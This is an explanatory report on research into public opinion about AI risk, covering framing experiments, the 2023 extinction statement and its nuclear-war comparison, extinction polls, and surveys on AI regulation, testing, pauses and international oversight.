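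| How important is it for the federal government to regulate AI? | no significant difference | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all future problems before releasing more AI? | no significant difference | +0.31 |

The researchers report the same two figures, +0.24 and −0.67, for support for developing AI and for whether its benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error. If the figures for development are right, the risks article reduced support for developing AI about three times as much as it raised the importance people placed on regulating it. The benefits article made people more favorable to AI without reducing their support for regulation. Support for AI and support for regulating it are therefore not opposites, and a message that changes one may barely affect the other.

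"Regulate" could also cover anything from labels on deepfakes to a licence for every new model. The last question is closer to a specific measure, because understanding the problems before release would presumably require testing. But it is about what scientists should do rather than what the law should force companies to do. It also sets a standard that no technology could meet, since nobody can foresee every problem.

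The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page. People who had no article to read could not be removed this way, so the groups that read one may have contained more careful respondents. This could distort comparisons with the definition-only group, but it would have much less effect on the comparison between the two articles, whose readers differed by 0.91 points in their support for development. Each article also made many arguments at once, so the unfeeling robots may account for much of that difference or none of it.

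### One reading and years of exposure

Dividing each difference by the width of its scale gives a rough comparison of the three main experiments.

| What differed | Outcome | Difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures alone (2020) | Support for AI | not significant |
| A hopeful sentence or a warning (2020) | Support for AI | 4.5% |
| Humanlike or plain wording (2026) | Worry about losing control | under 1% |
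| Before and after articles about danger (2026) | AI's effect on society | 10% |
| An article about risks or none (2024) | Support for development | 11% |
| An article about risks or none (2024) | Importance of regulation | 3.5% |

Articles about danger or risk changed opinions of AI more than pictures or wording did. That fits the survey in which calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" made no detectable difference. However, people saw the pictures only briefly, whereas the articles about danger were several pages long. The only specific measure that any of the experiments asked about was a ban on AI, and the researchers averaged those answers with the answers to two other questions.

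All three studies also recorded opinions immediately after people had looked or read. Some of the changes may have disappeared by the next morning. Other effects may be too small to notice after one picture but build up over years. Suppose a single robot picture lowers support for AI by 0.02 on Bingaman and colleagues' scale from 0 to 4, where answers typically vary by about 0.9 around the average. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that effect, an experiment that compares two groups would need:

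people in each group = 2 × (2.8 × 0.9 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 32,000

No experiment described here comes near that size. Yet fifty such pictures would lower support by a full point if their effects added up. The effects may not add up, since someone who has already seen many pictures of robots may not react to the next one.

As with the killer-robot films, every participant had already seen such pictures for years, so the experiments can't show what Americans would think of AI if editors had always illustrated it with photographs of programmers and server rooms. The Dutch survey on ChatGPT covered a longer period but did not include pictures. A news website could run a better test by showing pictures of robots to a random half of its regular readers for a year and photographs of real systems to the rest, then asking both groups about particular laws.

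Even that would miss part of the Royal Society's argument, that stories influence politicians directly as well as through voters. A minister could drop an AI safety bill for fear of seeming to believe in the Terminator, like the disarmament organisations that turned Noel Sharkey's group away, and a survey of the public would not detect it.

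## The 2023 extinction statement and the comparison with nuclear war

One of the articles that left Hou and colleagues' readers gloomier about AI came from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The organisation is better known for its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words published on 30 May 2023. The signatories asked the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

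The statement was short on purpose. The organisation explained that people found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. It wanted to open up that discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that its introduction was more than twice as long as the statement itself.

### A category without a picture

The statement places the risk of extinction from AI alongside "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" without arguing that AI could cause extinction. The word "other" implies that AI already belonged in that category. In Moscovici's terms, this is anchoring with almost no objectification. Readers could picture nuclear war from photographs of Hiroshima, and in 2023 they remembered COVID-19. But the statement doesn't describe what extinction from AI would look like or who would cause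 it, so readers have to draw on images of nuclear war, pandemics or films.

Pandemics and nuclear war suggest different pictures of AI risk. A virus spreads without anyone wanting it to, while a nuclear war starts when somebody gives an order. People who compare AI with a pandemic might ask for early warning and preparation, and those who compare it with nuclear war might ask for treaties between rival powers. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, used both comparisons in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Hendrycks said the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, so it was not too early to prepare for AI. Hendrycks added that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that AI needed the same effort.

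### What nuclear history recommends

The statement does not name any measures for reducing the risk, but nuclear history provides many examples. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. The table lists some of the proposals it describes.

| Nuclear precedent | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | an international agency that sets safety standards and inspects |
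| Baruch Plan of 1946 | an international monopoly on the resources for the most dangerous AI |
| Controls on uranium and plutonium | controls on advanced chips |
| Safety rules for nuclear power | developers must show that risks are below a set level |
| Mutual assured destruction | rival powers deter each other by threatening AI infrastructure |
| Manhattan Project | a government-led programme to build advanced AI |

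The inspection agency is probably the best-known of these. The IAEA checks that countries with civilian nuclear programmes don't secretly divert material to weapons, and OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar body for AI in 2023. Inspectors need something they can count, such as the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb requires. The most powerful AI models require large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, so several of the works in Hatz's review recommend tracking chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium.

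Accepting the nuclear comparison does not commit someone to a particular measure, because the same history can also justify the opposite of cooperation. A Manhattan Project for AI would aim to win the kind of race that the Baruch Plan tried to prevent. In 2023 Hendrycks cited the world's success in cooperating over nuclear war. Two years later, Hendrycks and colleagues used the idea of deterrence to propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no country would try to dominate through AI because its rivals could attack the infrastructure it needed.

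Critics say the comparison fails in several places. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, but AI is useful throughout the economy. Governments built the first bombs, whereas private companies lead AI development. Chips are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation, and others can copy a trained model once someone releases it. AI may also change faster than an international body can write rules, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own. Governments also don't agree about the danger of AI as they largely did about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

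The point about Hiroshima matters most for public understanding because people already had a picture of what the bomb could do by the time governments negotiated over it. Campaigners who compare AI with nuclear war rely on that picture because people have no equivalent one for AI.

Hatz accepts most of these differences but still finds the comparison useful. Theories of deterrence give researchers precise terms for rivalry between AI powers. The failure of the Baruch Plan is also instructive. The Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and a country behind in AI could reject a similar plan for the same reason. Equally drastic proposals for AI are also harder to dismiss as naive because leading figures in the 1940s seriously discussed giving up national control of the bomb. Hatz also cites Mauricio Baker, who argues that checking compliance with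 an AI treaty could be as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare early.

Hatz selected works that already used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, so the review was likely to find some. The defence also works better for experts than for the public. A researcher can learn from the Baruch Plan without believing that AI resembles a bomb, but most poll respondents have probably never heard of the plan and can rely only on the resemblance.

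### Most Americans agree, but few put AI first

Days after the statement came out, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults about it and adjusted the results to represent the population. It estimated that 59% agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When it asked instead whether people supported or opposed the statement, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

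An earlier poll by Rethink Priorities, in April 2023, gives a very different impression. Respondents chose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. An estimated 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, which ranked behind climate change, asteroids and pandemics.

The two results are compatible. Suppose a woman thinks nuclear war has a 10% chance of ending humanity, climate change 8% and AI 5%. She can agree with the statement, since a 5% chance of everyone dying is a good reason to make preventing it a priority. But if a pollster allows her only one answer, she will choose nuclear war, and the pollster will not be able to distinguish her from someone who has never thought about AI.

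Other pollsters have used formats between these two. YouGov (2025) let Americans choose up to three causes from a list, as it had done in Britain. Elsey and Moss (2024) had 1,452 British adults write down three causes of their own in *British public perception of existential risks*. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans to rate nine possible causes one at a time.

| What people had to do | Survey | AI | Nuclear war or weapons |
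|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | 4% | 42% |
| Write down the three likeliest causes | Elsey and Moss, Britain, 2024 | 9% | 42% |
| Choose up to three causes from a list | YouGov, US, August 2025 | 16% | 55% |
| Say whether each cause is likely | YouGov, US, April 2023 | 44% | 70% |
| Say whether each cause concerns them | YouGov, US, April 2023 | 46% | 66% |
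| Agree or disagree with the statement | Rethink Priorities, US, June 2023 | 59% | not asked |

Nuclear war ranks above AI wherever people could name both. The ratio is ten to one when people choose a single cause, but less than two to one when they rate each separately. An advocate and a sceptic can therefore both quote accurate figures and still disagree completely about how worried the public is.

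### What a list adds

Writing down causes is the closest of these formats to a free-association task, so the 9% that Elsey and Moss found is the best estimate of how many people think of AI unprompted when they think of extinction. In 2023, 17% of Britons had chosen "robots/artificial intelligence" from YouGov's list. Climate change was more common without a list, with 58% writing it down and 38% choosing it. People wrote three causes but ticked only about two, which should have lowered every figure in the YouGov poll, yet the figure for AI was higher there.

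Nuclear war rose too, but for a reason that can't explain the figure for AI. Many people in the open survey wrote just "war", which Elsey and Moss counted separately. They could have ticked "nuclear war" if the survey had listed it.

Elsey and Moss suggest that some people had not thought of AI until they saw it on a list, and that others had thought of it but feared looking silly. The April 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities contains a little evidence of embarrassment. In that survey, 9% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years, but respondents guessed on average that 18% did. They may have been attributing to others a fear they didn't want to admit, or they may have guessed too high.

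Both British surveys counted robots together with AI, so they can't show how many people pictured a humanlike machine.

Naming a danger also seems to make it more worrying. Early in YouGov's April 2023 poll, before YouGov had named any cause, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that the human race would end. Later in the same poll, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. Anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons also fears extinction, so the general question should have produced the higher figure. People seem to react to what they can picture, and a nuclear war is easier to picture than an unspecified end of humanity.

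In a separate YouGov survey, 41% of respondents were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Nuclear weapons are a technology, and a much larger share of Americans had worried about them in 2023, so many respondents were probably thinking of newer inventions. Signatories of the extinction statement wanted to change this habit of thought so that people would class AI with catastrophes instead of new gadgets.

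Question order mattered less than critics had expected. An earlier, larger YouGov poll of 20,810 people asked about AI ending humanity just after questions about superhuman intelligence and a pause in development. Readers complained that those questions had primed people. YouGov then removed or moved them, added the other eight causes, and again found that 46% were concerned.

Whether the question set a deadline mattered more. In YouGov's poll, which set no deadline, 44% of Americans thought it likely that AI would end humanity. When Rethink Priorities asked about the next fifty years, 22% thought it at least moderately likely. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people to estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as a number. The average answer was 26%, pulled up by a few very high answers, while the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%.

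Even "concerned" is ambiguous, because it can mean that a person thinks something is likely, thinks it would be terrible, or often worries about it. In April 2023, 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

### From 2016 to 2026

YouGov has used the same list in Britain since 2016, when 5% chose robots or AI. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that the figure rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and warnings from many experts. AI was the only cause that people chose more often over those 15 months. Answers also shift with other news. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the share of Britons choosing nuclear war rose from 43% to 61% within weeks.

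The share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race fell from 46% in April 2023 to 37% in March 2025, then rose to 43% in June 2025, according to YouGov (2025). The latest increase is mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

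The list format had shown a different partisan split. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI as one of the most likely causes of extinction. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. When a poll makes people choose among causes, a party whose members are more worried about another cause can look less worried about AI than it is.

Some of the figures from September 2026 are much higher. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on another poll in which about two thirds saw a moderate risk. Quinnipiac's wording is weaker than YouGov's, since something can potentially threaten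 human survival without causing "the end of the human race". Concern has probably grown, but the difference between 43% and 73% doesn't measure by how much.

The Quinnipiac poll also found that 52% of people were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The majority's fear fits the Terminator badly but the nuclear comparison quite well, since nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly because of what people might do with them.

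High numbers in such polls don't mean that people want to vote on the subject. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction likely without naming it. That leaves about 2% who did both:

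named AI, among those who thought extinction likely = 2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7%

named AI, among everyone else = 4 ÷ 73 ≈ 5%

The difference between these figures could easily be due to rounding. Voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than others to call it a top issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigners cannot build a public movement by talking about extinction, and these answers are consistent with that. However, asking for the "top two issues" forces a choice, just as asking for the "likeliest cause" does, and a voter who names rent and health care cannot also name AI.

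Agreement with the statement varies a good deal between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites two other surveys that used the statement's exact wording. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, but in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Kestin and Soares asked people at a March 2026 Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* whether they agreed. Of the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, 93% agreed before and 96% agreed after.

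Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Soares co-wrote the book and gave the talk, so some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted, and there was no comparison group. The audience was also unusual in starting with a median estimate of about 50%.

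### Why some people reject the statement

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked 1,101 new respondents for their opinion of the statement and their reasons, then grouped the reasons of the 342 who disagreed into themes. An answer could count under several themes.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | climate change or war is more serious |
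| Not extinction | 23% | AI will not wipe out humanity |
| Not yet | 22% | today's AI is too weak to worry about |
| Control | 9% | people program AI and can switch it off |
| Benefits | 9% | AI will do more good than harm |
| Not capable | 5% | AI has no consciousness or emotions |
| Science fiction | 3% | the fear comes from films |
| Not physical | 1% | AI has no body |

Many people in the largest group objected to the comparison. One wrote "It's not nuclear war bad", and another thought it was unfair to rank AI with world crises. They had considered AI alongside nuclear war, as the statement did, and decided that it didn't belong there. Some of them still thought AI was dangerous and might support rules for it.

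But the comparison can't be reducing support for the statement by much. The 36% amounts to about 11% of everyone in the survey, and it includes people who mentioned climate change, which the signatories had left out. Some would have disagreed even without the comparison. Respondents could also read "alongside" as a claim that AI is exactly as serious as nuclear war, or only that it belongs somewhere on the same list.

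People who mentioned control pictured AI as an appliance that does what its programmers tell it and can be unplugged if it goes wrong. People in the "not capable" group thought AI lacked something a human mind has. One saw no reason for AI to take over when it feels no emotion. Carpenter's respondents had thought a weapon without feelings was more dangerous because, unlike a human soldier, it could have no mercy. Here the lack of feelings made AI seem harmless, because people were imagining a conqueror, who would need a motive.

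Only about ten of the 342 respondents dismissed the danger as science fiction. The disarmament organisations that had feared such ridicule would probably have expected far more such answers. The respondents were anonymous, so they had little reason to hide that they were thinking of films such as The Terminator, though some may still have given a more respectable reason.

The answers date from 2023, and some are now outdated. One person couldn't believe in the danger because Siri kept getting dictation wrong, and another because AI was only rewriting information. People who disagreed because AI was too weak may have changed their minds as it improved, but that improvement gives people who think climate change is more urgent no reason to change theirs.

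Differences between age groups are the best evidence that the comparison affects people's answers. Young Americans find extinction from AI more plausible than older ones do. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about it, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. Yet Rethink Priorities found that disagreement with the statement was highest among people aged 18 to 24. The reasons people gave may explain this. Among those who disagreed, 43% of the younger half named other priorities, compared with 28% of the older half, and climate change came up often. Many young people seem to believe in the danger but object to ranking it with the other risks in the statement. The low agreement among Harvard undergraduates fits this, although the evidence comes from several surveys with different samples.

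### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of the statement worried that people who think about extinction would pay less attention to biased software, false information and lost jobs. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

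Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about either existential threats from AI, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in tone.

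People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed the ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | yes |
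| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | yes |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | no |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | yes |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | no |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | no |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | no |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | no |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | no, but very close |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | no |

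The correction for multiple testing was necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few would look significant by chance. After the correction, reading about extinction still made AI seem more capable of causing it. The only result that supports the critics is the fall in May in how much present harms would matter, and it did not recur in the larger June sample.

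Concern about present harms may have held up because people don't seem to divide a fixed amount of worry between the two kinds of danger. Hoes and Gilardi found that ratings of existential and present risks formed two separate groups, so a person could rate both highly. People also started out thinking present harms much more likely, and reading five headlines did not change that order. The February result suggests another reason, which is that stories about AI wiping out humanity also portray AI as powerful, and a powerful AI could presumably take jobs and spread falsehoods too.

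However, the rating scales let people worry about everything, because nobody had to choose between a law against biased software and a law against dangerous superintelligence. The critics were also concerned about newspapers, research funders and parliaments, which have limited space, money and time. A minister who spends a summit discussing extinction can't spend those hours on facial recognition, whatever voters think. The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers indifferent to present harms, but they don't test whether governments neglect those harms.

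### The experiment nobody seems to have done

Participants in the extinction group read about existential threats in general, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of comparing AI with nuclear war. Rethink Priorities suggested in 2023 that researchers test messages with and without a comparison to other threats. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the nuclear comparison raises or lowers support for an international agency, or "IAEA for AI".

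Such an experiment would be simple. Some participants would read that extinction from AI should be a global priority, others would read the same sentence with nuclear war added, and others would read it with pandemics. All would then say whether they supported an agency with the power to inspect data centres. If support was around 50%, a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points would require:

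people in each group = 2 × 2.8² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Three groups would total about 4,700 people, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their last experiment. The researchers should also ask about a Manhattan Project for AI, because people who think of AI as a nuclear weapon may want inspectors but may also want their own country to build it first.

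## Which limits on AI people support, and what the questions compare AI to

People worried about AI compare it to other things besides nuclear weapons. Several pollsters have asked Americans whether the government should treat AI like a new medicine, which a company must test and a regulator must approve before it goes on sale.

### A poll that compared AI to medicines

In September and October 2025 the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that wants to prohibit superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three quarters of adults want strong regulation, with oversight "akin to pharmaceuticals". Respondents rated these approaches to advanced AI one at a time:

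- "slow, heavily regulated" development, which 73% supported
- regulation "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment", which about as many supported
- regulation like software, which came third
- an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, which 64% supported
- unrestricted development, which only a minority supported

Respondents could support both the pause and regulation like software. Regulation like software ranked above the pause, so at least 64% supported each, and at least 28% must have supported both. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development even though heavy regulation was their favourite approach, so some must have supported both.

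Just as many people supported heavy regulation when the question didn't mention medicines, so the comparison wasn't needed to produce a large majority. But both options were on the same list, so "like pharmaceuticals" may have influenced what respondents took heavy regulation to mean.

When a poll question compares AI to something else, the pollster has done the anchoring for the respondent. A medicine has a maker that wants to sell it, a regulator that can reject it, trials that reveal side effects and patients who benefit if it works. A respondent who supports regulating AI "like pharmaceuticals" accepts all of these parallels at once, and the pollster can then report that the public wants AI treated as a medicine. Few people seem to make this comparison themselves. None of the twenty groups of metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected from Americans was about medicines.

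Comparing AI to medicines can still be useful, because "regulation" could mean almost anything and most people know roughly what approving a medicine involves. But the comparison may win support from people who simply trust how their government regulates medicines. It also suggests that AI is a finished product that a regulator can test once, although companies often change a model after releasing it.

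Before it mentioned medicines, the survey had described "expert-level AI" differently, as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts and can treat patients, draft contracts and teach university courses. It said "superhuman AI" could "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations". Governments license human doctors and lawyers rather than putting them through drug trials, but the survey's list of approaches did not include licensing.

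These descriptions seem to have mattered. When respondents had to choose a single position, 17% said nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and 30% said the same about superhuman AI. The same people answered both questions, so the gap can't be due to differences between samples. They may have been reacting to the greater power of superhuman AI, or to a description that made it sound more like a rival than a colleague.

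The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the survey, had an interest in the results because it has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". One of the survey's positions closely matches the first condition, and Bryson Gillette sorted respondents into those who were "bought in" to continued development and those who were not. Another sponsor might have offered different positions, such as faster development with compensation for anyone harmed, though this doesn't make the figures wrong.

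### The alternative matters more than the comparison

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, describes a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. Some questions asked people to choose between two approaches, and others asked whether they supported or agreed with one. The survey can be used to compare the effect of mentioning medicines with the effect of changing the alternative.

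| Measure | Alternative in the question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security standards | no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Safety and security standards | a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI | no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | none | 71% | 13% |
| A formal review before release | none | 65% | 19% |
| A formal review, like that of new drugs | a light-touch approach | 68% | 20% |
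| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | none | 82% | 8% |

Support for a formal review was 68% when the question compared AI to new drugs and 65% when it didn't. The survey's margin of error was 4.2 points, so this difference could be due to chance. Only the question about new drugs offered an alternative, so the results don't isolate the effect of the comparison. But they give no reason to think that the comparison creates the majority support.

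Changing the alternative had a much larger effect. A ban attracted 63% of voters when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when it was mandatory standards. At least 42% of voters therefore preferred a ban to no regulation but did not prefer it to standards. Campaigners for and against a ban could each accurately quote the figure that favors their side.

The "ban" was a pause that would have lasted only until research proved more powerful systems safe. The last measure in the table is similar, but it concerns AI smarter than humans rather than AI more powerful than today's. 82% of people agreed with it, which may overstate support, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, and nobody had to give up anything to agree with this one.

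The standards option also contained vivid images, describing safeguards that would stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control. The option without regulation left users responsible for illegal acts. Someone may have chosen standards because they opposed bioweapons, without having a view on whether standards would prevent them.

In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), another advocacy group, asked 750 Republican voters two similar questions about overseeing AI. In one, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, rather than voluntary testing or no testing standards. In the other, 50% chose a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for new medicines. The FDA comparison may have lowered support, perhaps because some Republicans dislike the agency. But the questions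 also offered different answer options, which alone could explain the gap.

Some polls neither ask about specific measures nor compare AI to anything else. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of Americans in June and July 2026 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. In March, 74% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that the government wasn't doing enough. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% in a September AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Annenberg and AP-NORC both used panels recruited by random sampling, which represent the public better than panels of volunteers.

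Americans therefore want more regulation even when nobody has compared AI to anything. These questions can't show which rule they want, though.

A question that doesn't compare AI with medicines may not be neutral either. The Program for Public Consultation began its 2025 questionnaire by telling people that AI might create life-saving drugs and detect tumours earlier than doctors can. Its respondents were therefore also thinking about medicine, but as something AI could improve.

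### Testing, licensing, a pause or a prohibition

Testing has broad support whether pollsters ask about it alone or against weaker options, with 71% support among likely voters and 71% among Republicans. Polls ask less often about licensing, which requires a company to get official permission before it can release a model. The closest question is in the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, where 80% preferred allowing companies to release new models only after a government board had certified that the companies had dealt with extreme risks. The four choices ranged from pausing the technology altogether to letting companies develop it freely.

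That 80% doesn't show that people prefer licensing to testing, because the winning option combined certification with safety standards and no other option offered standards alone. The winning option also named bioweapons and cyberattacks as the risks companies would have to prevent.

Support for a pause or prohibition varies more. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported majority support in September for a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarized another poll that month as finding that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Shortly before the November elections, Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent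 AI.

The three results are compatible, because a voter can want companies to slow down, support a bill that would make them pause, and oppose superintelligence in particular. A bill with two parts also attracts people who care about only one, and people can oppose what a company does without wanting the law to forbid it.

Support for prohibition was much lower in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on AI that could have feelings or other experiences. Among the public, 31% agreed with banning such systems and 41% disagreed, but 66% wanted the government to regulate them immediately. Most (59%) also considered them more dangerous to humanity than AI without experiences. The public can apparently see a kind of AI as dangerous and want it regulated without much support for banning it.

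In these polls, majorities consistently support requiring companies to test their AI systems or show that they are safe. Majorities support an outright halt mainly when the alternative is doing nothing, when the question is about superintelligence, or when the proposed halt would end once AI is safe. Most of the figures on specific measures come from organisations that want more regulation, and all of them measure support before opponents have had much chance to campaign on cost or competition with China.

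### Who people want in charge

People who want AI regulated like a medicine presumably have a national agency in mind. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked about institutions without comparing AI to anything. They surveyed 2,000 adults in the American Life Panel, run by the research organisation RAND, in March and April 2025.

Respondents first rated how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 48% gave the highest rating and 78% gave at least a 6. When asked whom they would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems, they chose one answer from the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary and none of the above.

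The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who picked another answer, more than half chose one of the two kinds of partnership. Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. The answer could also express distrust of everyone on the list, which would fit the AP-NORC poll, where 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well.

A simpler explanation may be that people know what a drug regulator does, but "a multinational partnership" doesn't bring any particular building, official or rule to mind. Sargent and colleagues discuss an agency modelled on nuclear inspection and a shared laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, but their question mentioned neither. Respondents might have answered differently if it had, though their answers would then have been partly about nuclear inspectors or physicists.

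The question was also about who should run the systems, which is different from who should check them. A respondent might want a private company to run an AI model and a government agency to check it, but could choose only one answer.

Sargent and colleagues used regression to find which opinions were associated with each choice. Each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring was associated with 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", 12% higher odds of choosing the US government, and 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. People who worried more about China leading in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but no more or less likely to choose a multinational partnership.

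The institutions a poll lists affect the answers here, as the listed alternatives did for a ban. In a Fox News poll, 28% of voters wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. These answers account for almost all voters, so those who would have preferred an international body had to choose something else.

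### Choosing between pairs of proposals

Single questions make it hard to tell which part of a proposal people like. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) addressed this with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

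The eight possible proposals differed in their aim (strengthening "people's safety against AI harms" or strengthening technological innovation), their authors (government authorities or technology firms) and the level at which they applied (national or international). Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair.

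Suppose a German woman chooses national safety rules written by the government over international innovation rules written by companies. We can't tell from her choice alone which of the three features mattered to her. But the experiment collected about 128,000 choices between proposals that combined the features at random. If people choose safety proposals more often whatever the other features are, they must be responding to the aim itself.

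People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or about 56% to 44%. They preferred government authorities to technology firms, and international rules to national ones, by only about 3 points each.

The figure of 12 points understates the preference for safety, because in three sevenths of the pairs both proposals had the same aim and neither could win on it. When the aims differed, the gap was:

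12 ÷ (4/7) = 21 points

Respondents therefore chose safety over innovation in about 60% of direct comparisons. That is a clear preference, but much weaker than the 73% or 80% in polls on a single measure. Careless respondents probably account for part of the difference, since random clicking pulls every result towards 50%. Results also tend to be closer when people choose between two goods than when they are asked whether they want one of them. On average, people rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the midpoint of the scale.

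The preferences varied by country:

- **Safety or innovation.** People preferred safety in every country except China, where the difference was not statistically significant. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States.
- **Government or companies.** Americans, Britons, Chinese and Germans preferred government authorities. Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.
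- **National or international.** People in five countries preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference.

Respondents to the RAND survey often chose multinational partnerships. That finding and the experiment's American result both suggest that Americans don't object to international oversight, but the experiment provides no evidence that they prefer it.

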